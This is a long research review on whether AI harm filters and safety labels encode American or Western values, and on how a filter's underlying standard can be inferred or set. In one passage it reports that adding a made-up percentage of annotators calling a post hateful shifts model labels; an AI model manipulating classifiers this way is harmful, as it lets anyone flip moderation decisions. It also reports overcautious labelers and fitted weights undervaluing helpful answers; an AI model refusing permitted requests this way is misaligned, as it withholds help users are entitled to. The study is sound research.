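Critics often say that AI safety labels encode Western values. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) provided early support for this by comparing datasets and models with people's judgments of hate speech and of whether behavior is socially acceptable. The datasets and models aligned best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and least with nonbinary people and non-native English speakers. However, Saakyan and colleagues report that 97 percent of the raters in the *NLPositionality*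 dataset came from one cultural zone, so few of them could represent the rest of the world.

CREHate allows a fairer comparison, because every country labeled the same posts. Lee and colleagues had several models of the time label them without naming a country, and measured how often each model matched each country's majority:

| Country | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% | 70.6% | 67.5% |
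| United Kingdom | 79.7% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Australia | 78.0% | 72.4% | 68.3% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 69.3% | 68.4% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 71.9% | 68.2% |

GPT-4's results support the critics. The model matched American labels best and Singaporean labels worst, and noisier labels from Singapore don't fully explain the gap. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95 percent of the American labels and 87 percent of the Singaporean ones. But the gap is similar in size to those between people in different countries, since GPT-4 matched the Singaporean labels about as often as South Africa's majority did.

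The other two models fit the claim less well. GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels better than American ones, and Google's Flan-T5 matched American labels least, by a small margin. Testing GPT-3.5 alone would not have supported the conclusion that language models favor American views of hate speech.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models notice a local taboo when the user has not asked about it. For each of ten countries, the researchers wrote 100 requests that include a cultural mistake as a detail in a larger task. In one, a user in Türkiye asks about something else but mentions a plan to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. Two native speakers per country chose the final requests. GPT-5.2 scored the responses, passing those that pointed out the mistake. In a check covering seven of the countries, its agreement with human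 judges had a kappa of 0.75.

The average pass rates of ten leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were:

| Country | Taboos noticed |
|---|---|
| United States | 69.5% |
| South Korea | 59.8% |
| Indonesia | 52.9% |
| Germany | 51.6% |
| Japan | 51.5% |
| Spain | 47.2% |
| France | 46.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 44.1% |
| Türkiye | 38.5% |
| India | 37.7% |

The United States comes first by a wide margin, but the rest of the ranking doesn't divide the West from everywhere else. The models noticed more South Korean and Indonesian taboos than French or Spanish ones, so "American" would describe this result better than "Western". Even "American" needs some caution, because each country had its own list of taboos and the American ones may have been easier to spot. Each country was also tested in only one language, so the test can't separate knowledge of India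 from skill in Hindi.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the failures. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same taboos directly, the models recognized 83.2 percent of them, compared with 49.9 percent when the taboo was a detail in a larger task. A labeling model asked only "is this harmful?" may pass a text that it would flag if the prompt asked about local customs. Training on a country's language didn't solve the problem. Most of the models built for particular countries detected fewer than 15 percent of their own country's taboos, and several detected none.

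Disagreements about offensiveness don't always separate Western regions from the rest either. One D3CODE comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Most raters in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the regions around India and China did not. No label could match "the Western view" of this comment, because the majorities in North America and Western Europe disagreed.

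A shared written definition can also bring a model's labels close to those of people outside the West. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual speakers of South Asian languages labeled 3,000 model responses, and GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs (kappa = 0.64). The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's prompt, so the result doesn't show whether they would have chosen that standard themselves.

This evidence suggests that GPT-4 leaned toward American judgments of hate speech and that more recent models do best on American taboos. There is weaker support for the broader claim that labeling models match Western judgments. A model that agrees with American labels is also agreeing with a majority of Americans, and the 100 Americans in PluriHarms often disagreed with one another.

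### Telling a model which country to consider

Naming another country in the prompt, an obvious remedy for a model that leans toward American judgments, did not bring GPT-4's labels closer to that country's own. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a post was hate speech "in Singapore", for example. Naming the country changed 6.5 to 8 percent of the labels, but agreement with Singapore's labels fell from 74.7 to 73.3 percent.

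Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, got better results on the same posts with a different prompt, telling the model that the statement "was made in" a certain country and then asking whether it was hateful. Flan-T5's labels moved closer to those of local annotators in all five countries. GPT-3.5's results were uneven, and its labels stayed closer to those of American, British and Australian annotators than to those of annotators in Singapore and South Africa. Naming the language of a post also improved GPT-3.5's results on posts in Arabic, French, German and Hindi.

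The difference in wording may matter. A model told where a post comes from can use this to work out what a slang word means, but judging whether the post is hateful *in* Singapore also requires knowledge of what Singaporeans think. The models differed too, and Flan-T5 had more room to improve because its initial agreement with the dataset's labels was low (a kappa of 0.30).

Masud and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 demographic personas. As a man, it marked 46 percent of posts hateful, compared with 54 percent as a woman and 58 percent as a nonbinary person. The researchers compared these labels only with the overall majority, so the test doesn't show whether the labels resembled the views of real men, women or nonbinary people. Occhipinti and colleagues made that comparison for offensiveness and found that some personas moved models' judgments further from those of the real group.

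Models respond to claims about public opinion, even false ones. When Masud and colleagues added an invented statistic, for example that 75 percent of annotators had called a post hateful, the labels moved with the number. A team with real survey data could use this to bring a model closer to local opinion, but anyone able to edit a post could also change its label by adding a made-up percentage.

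More recently, Saakyan and colleagues prompted two small models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, to predict whether raters in each cultural quadrant would find an item unsafe, and trained two still smaller models to do the same. The models did better than a rule that always answers "unsafe" on DICES and CREHate, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. The researchers conclude that such models shouldn't replace raters from different cultures. Larger models might do better, and many of the quadrant labels come from only a few raters, which would limit any model's score.

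Models were somewhat more useful for finding the items that people should check. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish culturally sensitive comments from those considered safe in every quadrant. The better one, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.72. This is a modest improvement over the roughly 0.67 that a model would have scored by labeling every comment sensitive, since half of them were. A team that can afford human raters for only some of its texts might still prefer to select them with this model rather than at random.

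A model predicts a person's harm ratings better from examples of that person's judgments than from a description of the person. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict individual people's ratings of 50 requests on the PluriHarms scale. With no information about the rater, its predictions were off by 26 points on average. Giving it the whole group's average ratings hardly helped, with an error of 25 points. A summary of the rater's values, which a model wrote from 100 of that person's earlier ratings, reduced the error to 23 points, and showing GPT-4.1 those 100 ratings reduced it to 20. Some of the gain may come from learning that a person tends to give high numbers.

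This could work for a personal assistant that adapts to its user. It is less useful to a company that filters training data, because the company has to keep or remove each page for everyone.

### Moderating in an unfamiliar language

Outside English, labelers often have trouble understanding a text before they can judge whether it is harmful. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, North African Arabic, or Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. Most built systems to detect harmful content or language tools that such systems need.

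One person in the industry said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. The company tried to match texts with suitable moderators, but its software often failed to identify the language. Labels made this way don't encode a Kenyan conception of harm, even though the moderators are Kenyan.

Some of the errors come from software designed around English. Developers often reduce words to their roots before training a filter. One Tamil researcher described how a common tool reduces the word for nipples, which appears in sexual harassment, to a root that means "sprout". The filter then misses the word. No one involved believes the harassment is acceptable, so debating values would not fix the error.

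Other examples do involve a different standard. A Swahili researcher said that Google's Perspective API scores "fat" as an insult and "dawg" as friendly, as many Americans would. In Kenya, the researcher said, calling someone a dog is disrespectful, while fatness can suggest beauty and wealth. A team that uses such scores to choose texts for people to label will choose the wrong ones.

The interviews also show why one label per country isn't enough. A team working on Tamil consulted feminist activists and survivors of harassment about how to label comments. The team found that "shuttlecock" was used as an insult against Muslim women who wear burqas. It also labeled comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of harassment. A researcher on the team expected that gig workers, who are usually men, would have called those comments harmless. Both groups are local, so hiring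 more local labelers would not by itself determine which view ends up in the filter.

These accounts come from experts who mostly work outside the large platforms, many of whom compete with those companies for data and funding. Only four had worked on trust and safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The experts know the languages well, but their explanations of why the companies behave as they do are less certain.

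Background notes can help outsiders judge comments when a platform has too few native speakers. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave translated Korean comments to students from Indonesia and Germany. Two students marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. Koreans had labeled it inoffensive because people who worked with the Japanese colonial government are widely condemned in Korea.

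The researchers then had GPT-4o search the web and write a note on the background of each comment, without saying whether the comment was offensive. With these notes, the accuracy of three non-Korean participants rose from 22 to 61 percent, and GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 67 to 92 percent. The test used only 12 comments, and the participants labeled the same ones twice, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing the comments again.

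In a larger test with 171 comments, three copies of GPT-4o labeled each comment using the notes, and three non-Korean students decided the 28 on which the copies' labels differed. This system labeled 78 percent of the comments correctly, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o alone. Most of the gain from this "human–LLM collaboration" came from comments on which the three copies agreed, rather than from the students' decisions.

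A label counts as "right" here if it matched the majority of three Korean annotators. When all three annotators agreed, GPT-4o's unanimous labels were wrong 13 percent of the time. When the annotators split two to one, its unanimous labels were wrong 45 percent of the time, and each "wrong" label matched the dissenting annotator's choice.

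## What can be recovered from a trained filter

Developers don't always publish the labeling prompt or the labels, so an outsider may have to infer a filter's standard from its decisions. Comparing the filter's labels with those of Americans or Singaporeans shows how often they match, but people can give the same label for different reasons.

The goal is to find a value specification, a statement of what counts as harm, how to weigh harms against each other and which exceptions hold, complete enough to decide new cases. "Flag posts that help people take illegal drugs, unless the advice makes an overdose less likely" could be one clause of such a specification. If V is the value specification, L is the labeler who applies it and T is the training that turns labels into a filter, then the finished filter is:

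F = T(L(V))

An outsider can feed texts to F and record which ones it flags. The inverse problem is to find V from those decisions without knowing L or T.

### Different standards, same decisions

Suppose every text has a severity from 0 to 10. One company defines harmful as 3 or higher, but its lenient labeler flags only texts at 5 or higher. Another company defines harmful as 7 or higher, but its overcautious labeler also flags texts at 5 or higher. Both companies end up with filters that flag texts at 5 or higher, and no test can tell the filters apart. The difference appears only when the companies switch to labelers who follow the definitions exactly, which moves the first filter's threshold to 3 and the second's to 7.

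Weights cause a similar problem, because different weights can produce the same decisions. Suppose a filter gives a post 3 points for naming a dose and 2 points for praising the drug, and flags any total above 4. Multiplying all three numbers by ten changes neither the decisions nor the balance between the two features. Weights of 10 and 1 with a threshold of 10.5 also leave the decisions unchanged, since both versions flag a post only if it has both features, but naming a dose now counts ten times as much as praise instead of one and a half times.

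Two rules can also coincide because nobody has tried the text that separates them:

| Text | Mentions a drug | Encourages drug use | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dealer's advertisement | Yes | Yes | Flags |
| A story boasting about a night on MDMA | Yes | Yes | Flags |
| A soup recipe | No | No | Passes |
| The forum post about double-strength MDMA | Yes | Arguably not | Not tested |

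The first three rows fit "flag whatever mentions a drug" and "flag whatever encourages drug use" equally well. Testing the forum post would distinguish these two rules, but the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. If a tester has tried 1,000 of the combinations, a rule can still either flag or pass each of the other 24, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, rules fit every test.

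### Choosing the simplest explanation

Simplicity may not be enough to choose among those 16.8 million rules, even though most of them are absurd. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that simplicity can't separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Their subject is AI systems that infer people's goals from their behavior. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The observer knows how the person behaves in every situation, which is p(R), but can't see p or R separately.

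Any reward function fits the observed behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of such a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Some very simple pairs are useless as explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and happens to act this way, or one who wants only to do whatever they in fact do. Reversing both the goals and the planner also gives the same behavior and adds almost nothing to the program's length. For example, a labeler who marks dosing advice unsafe may think it dangerous and label it competently, or may think it saves lives and choose the wrong label every time.

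The labels don't rule out the wrong-button story. People reject it because they already assume that labelers mostly do what they mean to. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and connect their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why people so often agree about what others want.

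The proof that any reward function fits is trivial and secure. The claim about simplicity is less secure, because program length depends on the programming language and because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts of human values are longer than the useless ones. None of this matters for predicting a filter's next decision, but it matters to a developer who wants to correct the filter, because the right repair depends on whether flagging overdose advice was a mistake in applying the definition or a consequence of it.

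### Models of individual labelers

Even if perfect recovery is impossible, a useful approximation may still be possible. Oesterling and colleagues build small, readable models called Annotator Policy Models. They need only a set of texts and one labeler's labels, so they could describe either a person or a filter.

1. GPT-4o read the BeaverTails dataset and listed the words and phrases that mattered for safety.
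2. The researchers removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", for example. This left 483 concepts.
3. Software that compares meanings marked which concepts each text contained, about ten per text on average.
4. For each labeler, the researchers fitted a model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from those concepts.

They tried two kinds of model. One adds up weights:

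probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈₃x₄₈₃))

Each x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and no weight w can be negative. Because b is normally negative, a text with none of the concepts counts as safe. The other kind is a list of rules joined by "or", where each rule is made of concepts joined by "and". A made-up example is "(MDMA and dose) or (rifle and assembly steps)".

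On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, these models correctly predicted 71 to 83 percent of the labels from five labeling models, and 90 or 91 percent of the dataset's original human labels. That is impressive for models a person can read in a minute, but accuracy alone can be misleading. For example, the rules for one small Qwen model were 73 percent accurate but caught only 47 percent of the texts it had labeled unsafe.

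Each pair of the five labeling models also gave different labels to 10 to 20 percent of the texts. The rules fitted to GPT-4o mispredict 19 percent of its labels, so a model's labels can differ from its own rules' predictions about as much as from another model's labels. A small difference between two models' rules may therefore come from the fitting.

Large differences are easier to find. Oesterling and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to label as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. They fitted a model to each set of labels and compared the concepts. The concepts used only by Alice's model were all about drugs, and those used only by Bob's were all about weapons. The test shows that the method can recover a known difference, although few real labelers disagree about whether an entire subject is safe.

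A harder test checks whether the concepts cause the labels or only tend to accompany them. GPT-4o rewrote texts labeled unsafe to remove the concepts the small models relied on, and the original labelers judged the new versions. The small models and the labelers agreed on most of the rewritten texts. Some rewrites only added a note that the text was fictional, so they provide little evidence about the concepts.

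### What the portraits of human raters found

Oesterling and colleagues then modeled human raters, using 350 chatbot conversations from DICES that 123 raters had each judged. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of objecting, and still others flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. In the published examples of all three patterns, the experts considered the replies safe.

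The researchers infer that the raters who reacted to the user misunderstood the task, and they attribute the other two patterns to ambiguity in the policy. These readings are plausible, but the rules alone can't confirm them. A rater might have understood the task and believed that a friendly reply to a hateful message is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show who disagrees "on what, but not why".

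Rules were also fitted to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. In another, college-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, and raters with less education did not. Each example is a single conversation, so neither is good evidence of a general difference between the groups.

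### Exceptions that the models cannot express

Annotator Policy Models assume that no concept can make a text safer. Oesterling and colleagues make this assumption for a sensible reason, since a model might otherwise learn that a text is safe because it mentions food. But when a labeling policy makes an exception for harm reduction, that concept does make a text safer.

Suppose a labeler flags the message "take two MDMA tablets" but passes a forum post because it also tells readers to test their tablets and keep a friend nearby. If the post contains every concept in the message plus some others, a model that adds up concept weights can't score the post lower than the message when no weight is negative. In a rule-based model, any rule that the message satisfies also covers the post. Both kinds of model must flag the post if they flag the message, so neither can represent this labeler.

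A researcher can get around this by adding a concept such as "dosing advice without a safety warning", much as Oesterling and colleagues use separate concepts for a chatbot that complies and one that refuses. But the researcher has to suspect the exception first, and an audit is most useful for finding exceptions that nobody suspected.

The assumption also affects their proposal for including minorities, which is to add rules found only in underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. This protects a group that sees a harm the majority misses, but it does not help drug users who think the majority is wrong to flag advice they rely on, because added rules can only flag more content.

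### Principles behind a set of preferences

A language model can also write the standard in ordinary sentences. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, starts with written principles and has a model judge responses by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred, then looks for the short list of principles that best allows a language model to reproduce those choices. These choices are general preferences between answers, not harm labels.

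A model first proposes principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the researchers keep those that most often match the recorded choices.

The method works on simple cases. Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs of answers from three arbitrary rules, including a preference for cats over dogs and for lemon ice cream over raspberry, and the recovered principles often closely matched the rules. The researchers also reversed people's choices in a real dataset, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o matched 27 percent of these reversed choices on its own and 66 percent when given principles recovered from other reversed pairs.

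Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles can fit the same data equally well, and that a principle may match people's choices without having guided them. Some lists for the unreversed data included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. The raters probably did not intend to reward wordiness, but answers that cover more ground are usually longer.

### Who applies the principles

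Two of the method's developers later helped write a critique of it, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes three roles that a language model plays in the method. The discoverer proposes principles, the annotator decides which response each principle favors, and the executor combines those verdicts into a choice.

Suppose a user asks how to take MDMA more safely, and one response gives advice while the other refuses. The recovered principles are "don't assist drug use", "reduce the risk of injury" and "answer the question". The advice wins a majority vote by two to one. If the executor instead follows only the relevant principle with the best record, and that principle is "don't assist drug use", the refusal wins. A language model given the same three principles could choose either response, and the list doesn't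 specify which.

Clifford and colleagues ran experiments with six models and three preference datasets. Given identical principles, a language model and a majority vote chose the same response only 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Rewriting the weaker principles raised agreement to 78 percent.

Models also interpret the principles differently. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favored about 73 percent of the time. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 81 percent of the time. Inconsistency within each model could therefore explain much of the disagreement between models, but not all.

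The language models reproduced about 65 percent of people's choices on new pairs. That is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, though a perfect score was impossible because people's choices are partly inconsistent. Some of the accuracy also comes from the model applying the principles, which can fill gaps in them with its own preferences. If a company published such a list of principles as the values behind its data, readers would need to know which model had applied it. Harm labels made under a detailed definition may be easier to reconstruct than general preferences, but these experiments didn't test that.

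### Values that no single choice reveals

More data would not recover every value. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a person's choices about individual cases do not reveal some of their values about how a rule should behave overall, such as treating people equally.

Their proof uses an example with two goods and two recipients. Suppose a clinic has two drug-testing kits to give to Carla and Dev. The manager cares mostly about equality (a weight of 0.9) but slightly favors Carla, who is a relative (a weight of 0.1). The possible allocations score as follows:

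| Kit 1 | Kit 2 | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Carla | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Carla | Dev | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Dev | Carla | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Dev | Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks the manager who should get kit 1, without mentioning kit 2. Equality favors giving kit 1 to whichever of Carla and Dev doesn't get kit 2. If the manager weighs both possibilities equally, the equality considerations cancel out, and the manager answers based on family. The same happens when the researcher asks about kit 2. The researcher concludes that Carla should get both kits, which scores 0.10, although the manager would much prefer one kit each.

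The theorem generalizes this. If a value balances exactly in this way on every question, the answers of a person who holds it and one who doesn't follow the same pattern and differ only in how noisy they are. Even unlimited data would be consistent with any weight on that value from zero to just under one.

The proof assumes that the person treats every possible behavior of the rule in other cases alike and has to pick one of the two options. It also assumes that the researcher doesn't know how noisy the person's answers are, and that adding a value doesn't change how the person trades off the others. A manager who knew where kit 2 had gone would answer differently, and the theorem would not apply. Values that balance less perfectly do affect the person's answers, but a researcher can misread the effect. Someone who wanted Carla to have slightly more than half of the kits would name her every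 time, and could appear to want her to have them all.

The theorem concerns one person's choices between two options, but safe-or-unsafe labels have a similar limitation. A labeler might want a filter to treat festival-goers and homeless drug users alike, but no label on a single post can express that. An outsider could measure whether the finished filter treats the two groups alike, but not whether anyone wanted it to.

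Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices. Long written definitions also state at least part of the standard in advance, so nobody has to infer that part afterward.

### Predicting which posts countries block

Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse-engineer real moderation decisions in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*. They collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, some of them censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, and trained classifiers to predict where each tweet was censored.

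The decisions follow patterns that a classifier can learn from examples. The best classifiers reached an overall F1 of 0.93, and scores for individual countries ranged from about 0.86 for Russia to 0.96 for France. GPT-4o, which had no training on these decisions, was right only about half the time.

Interpreting the patterns was much harder. The researchers calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. For Germany and France, the influential terms included references to the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the US Supreme Court. Accounts that posted banned material may have discussed the hearings often, since it seems unlikely that either country objected to the hearings themselves. For India, one influential term was "MSG", which looks like spam to an outsider but refers to a religious group.

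Three language models also wrote explanations of why a tweet might have been censored. Evaluators rated these about 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and Yadav and colleagues concluded that censorship is predictable but "largely unexplained". Even that rating may be too high, because the evaluators had no official reasons to compare the explanations with. The tweets came from a 1 percent sample of Twitter, and some had disappeared before the researchers could collect them. The classifiers received only the text and the countries, so they could not distinguish a court order from the company's own decision.

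### What testing can and cannot establish

Differences between two filters are the easiest thing to recover, because a tester can run both on the same texts and read the ones on which they disagree, without knowing the full policy behind either. Yadav and colleagues gave two chatbots 1,360 questions on politically sensitive subjects in China. A version of DeepSeek R1 refused 47 percent and GPT-4o-mini refused 41 percent. DeepSeek refused more questions about past protests and party leaders, while GPT-4o-mini refused more about religious freedom and forced organ harvesting.

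Testing can also show how a filter treats a particular kind of text. If a filter flags none of 300 randomly chosen posts with overdose advice, its flag rate for such posts is very probably below 1 percent, since a filter with a 1 percent rate would flag none of them only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester can also delete one sentence at a time from the forum post to find out which passages affect the filter's output.

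Random testing often misses rare exceptions in a filter. If an exception affects one text in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 texts has a 61 percent chance of containing no example of it. A tester can write examples instead, but only of exceptions that somebody has thought of.

The developer's reasons for a decision are harder to recover. Suppose a filter passes the forum post. More tests could show whether it does so because the post warns of an overdose or because the post doesn't name a dealer, but not whether the developer allowed such warnings out of concern for drug users, on a lawyer's advice or by accident.

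A filter's decisions also do not show who chose its standard. A filter may match nurses' judgments although no nurse helped make it. Agreement with the public as a whole is even weaker evidence, because errors about different groups can cancel out, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

### What labeling records would add

Developers could spare outsiders much of this guesswork by keeping, and ideally sharing, a few records. With the written definition and the labels, anyone could check a sample of labels against the definition and tell whether a strict company used a lenient labeler or a lenient company used an overcautious one. The weights and threshold used in training would show how much of the filter's strictness came from choices made after labeling. With the prompt and the exact version of the labeling model, an outsider could add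 a harm reduction exception to the prompt, relabel the same texts and count how many labels change.

Developers should keep each labeler's label as well as the final one, because the final label alone doesn't show whether labelers disagreed. Clifford and colleagues recommend reporting which models discovered, annotated and executed a set of principles, and the same advice makes sense for safety labels. A dated note of who decided each difficult case would preserve information that testing the filter cannot recover.

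Letting labelers record that they were torn would also help. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. In simulations, letting people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

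Records have limits too. A written reason may not be the real one, and Oesterling and colleagues note that this is true of people as well as models. Nobody writes down an assumption that everyone on the team shares. And if a labeling model wrote the labels, the records would show that it marked the forum post unsafe under a definition that could be read either way, but not why. Finding out why would require solving the inverse problem again for the labeling model.

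## Who sets the definition, and by what procedure

With complete labeling records, a drug user in Canberra could find out who decided that the advice on double-strength MDMA was unsafe, but might still ask what gave that person the right to decide.

### Who decides now

Several parties share the decision about how to define harm, often without knowing of each other. Policy staff at the company that develops a filter write the definition and can change it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules for model behavior as an evolving document that it revises partly in response to public feedback. OpenAI chooses which feedback to act on.

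The developer of the labeling model influences how it labels every case that the written definition leaves open, usually without knowing what the labels are for. Dataset creators decide which texts get labeled and which categories exist, and later teams inherit both choices when they reuse the data.

Legislators set some categories. According to Our Safer Schools, British rules require platforms to assess the risks to children from content such as instructions for "self-administering harmful substances". *Guidance on content harmful to children*, from the regulator Ofcom, has a section with examples of such content. The forum post gives instructions of a sort, so a platform with teenage users would have to consider whether it qualifies.

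In 2018 a Russian court fined the Andrey Rylkov Foundation, Moscow's only harm reduction organization, 800,000 rubles for "drug propaganda" over a very similar text, according to VICE's *Russia Is Punishing People for Helping Drug Users*. The foundation's newsletter had advised people who take mephedrone, a stimulant, to start with a small dose, but had not recommended the drug. The human rights organization Memorial warns that newer amendments, which make people fined twice within a year criminally liable, could also cover harm reduction advice.

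### One definition or one for each service

The simplest procedure is to publish one definition for everybody. Llama Guard comes close, since Meta published its definition and anyone can work out that the forum post probably violates it. Critics can quote the clause they object to. But a drug-checking service and a primary school get the same label, although their users need different things.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that lets the deployer, the organization running the service, define harm. The guard receives a written policy with each text, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs a label with its reasoning. A drug-checking service could permit dosing advice and ban dealers, while a school could ban both, and neither would have to train a filter on labels. *OpenGuardrails* similarly presents a guard whose categories of harm can be set separately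 for each request.

OpenAI concedes that its guard model can be less accurate than filters trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that it is too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content. Models also don't always follow the policy they are given. Even if they did, the procedure would only move the decision to the deployer, who may know no more about drug users than OpenAI does and may care more about advertisers.

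Many deployers will also keep whatever policy comes with the product. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another guard that accepts new rules at runtime, but its default taxonomy includes "politically sensitive content", so a deployer who never edits the default will screen for that too. OpenAI released ready-made policies for its guard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). These save small developers work and give OpenAI back some of the influence it had handed over.

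A deployer can't use its policy to restore what a developer has filtered out of the training data. A drug-checking service, for example, might permit questions about safer drug use that the model can't answer well.

### Weights that a deployer can change

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, separate the prediction of consequences from the judgment of how much they matter. For each request to a chatbot, a model lists who might be affected if the chatbot complied, which actions could harm or benefit them, and what effects would follow. It rates each effect's likelihood, extent and immediacy. A formula then combines the effects:

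harmfulness = sum over all effects of (action × likelihood × extent × immediacy)

Each term in the brackets is a weight. Benefits count as negative, and the request is unsafe if the total is above zero. There are 28 adjustable weights: 16 for kinds of harmful action, 10 for likelihood and extent, and 2 that discount delayed effects and benefits.

Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 labeled requests and found that a benefit had only 7.59 percent of the relative importance of a harm. They suggest that the people or models that produced the labels undervalued helpful answers. An ordinary filter could have the same bias without anyone being able to read it directly from the filter.

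Their example is a user who asks how phishing scams work. The three largest harms, all from deception, have weights of 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07, and the three largest benefits have weights of 0.13 each. With the smaller effects included, harms minus benefits come to −0.05, so the request counts as safe. If a bank raised the weight for deception by a fifth, the three harms would grow by a combined 0.07 and the request would count as unsafe.

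A question about taking MDMA more safely would be treated more favorably here than under most taxonomies, because the list of possible benefits includes preventing a death. A drug-checking service could also lower the weight for criminal activities. But none of the 28 weights distinguishes one kind of benefit from another, so preventing a death counts for more than satisfying someone's curiosity only if the model gives it a higher rating for extent or likelihood.

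The deployer also depends on the model's list of effects. People who checked a sample found only 54 percent of the harmful effects and 56 percent of the beneficial ones plausible. If the model predicts that the advice will attract new users but omits the overdoses the advice would prevent, adjusting the weights won't help much. *SafetyAnalyst* averaged an F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks, against WildGuard's 0.72, but Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether weights fitted to a community's labels capture that community's values.

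### A jury of predicted raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the deployer choose whose judgments the system follows, instead of choosing rules. Its model learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280, to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation for 12 jury seats. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

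The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the original raters. These juries reversed an average of 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions. Raters had disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the rest.

For the forum post, a moderator might want a jury of six nurses and six people who take MDMA. The dataset records gender, race, education, age, politics, parenthood and the importance of religion, but not occupation or drug use, so the moderator would have to collect new ratings first. The jurors also never meet, whereas on a real jury a nurse could tell a worried parent what happens to people who take a whole tablet, and the parent might change their mind.

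Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator could leave out an affected group, by accident or on purpose. They also worry that a company could use its jury to avoid blame, and they insist that the company remains responsible for the decisions.

### Asking the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

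Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this formula is considerably more demanding than a majority vote. Suppose 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B support a statement. Group A had about two thirds of the participants, so overall support is 83 percent. The statement would still fail, because its score is only 0.57 and the researchers' cut-off was 0.723.

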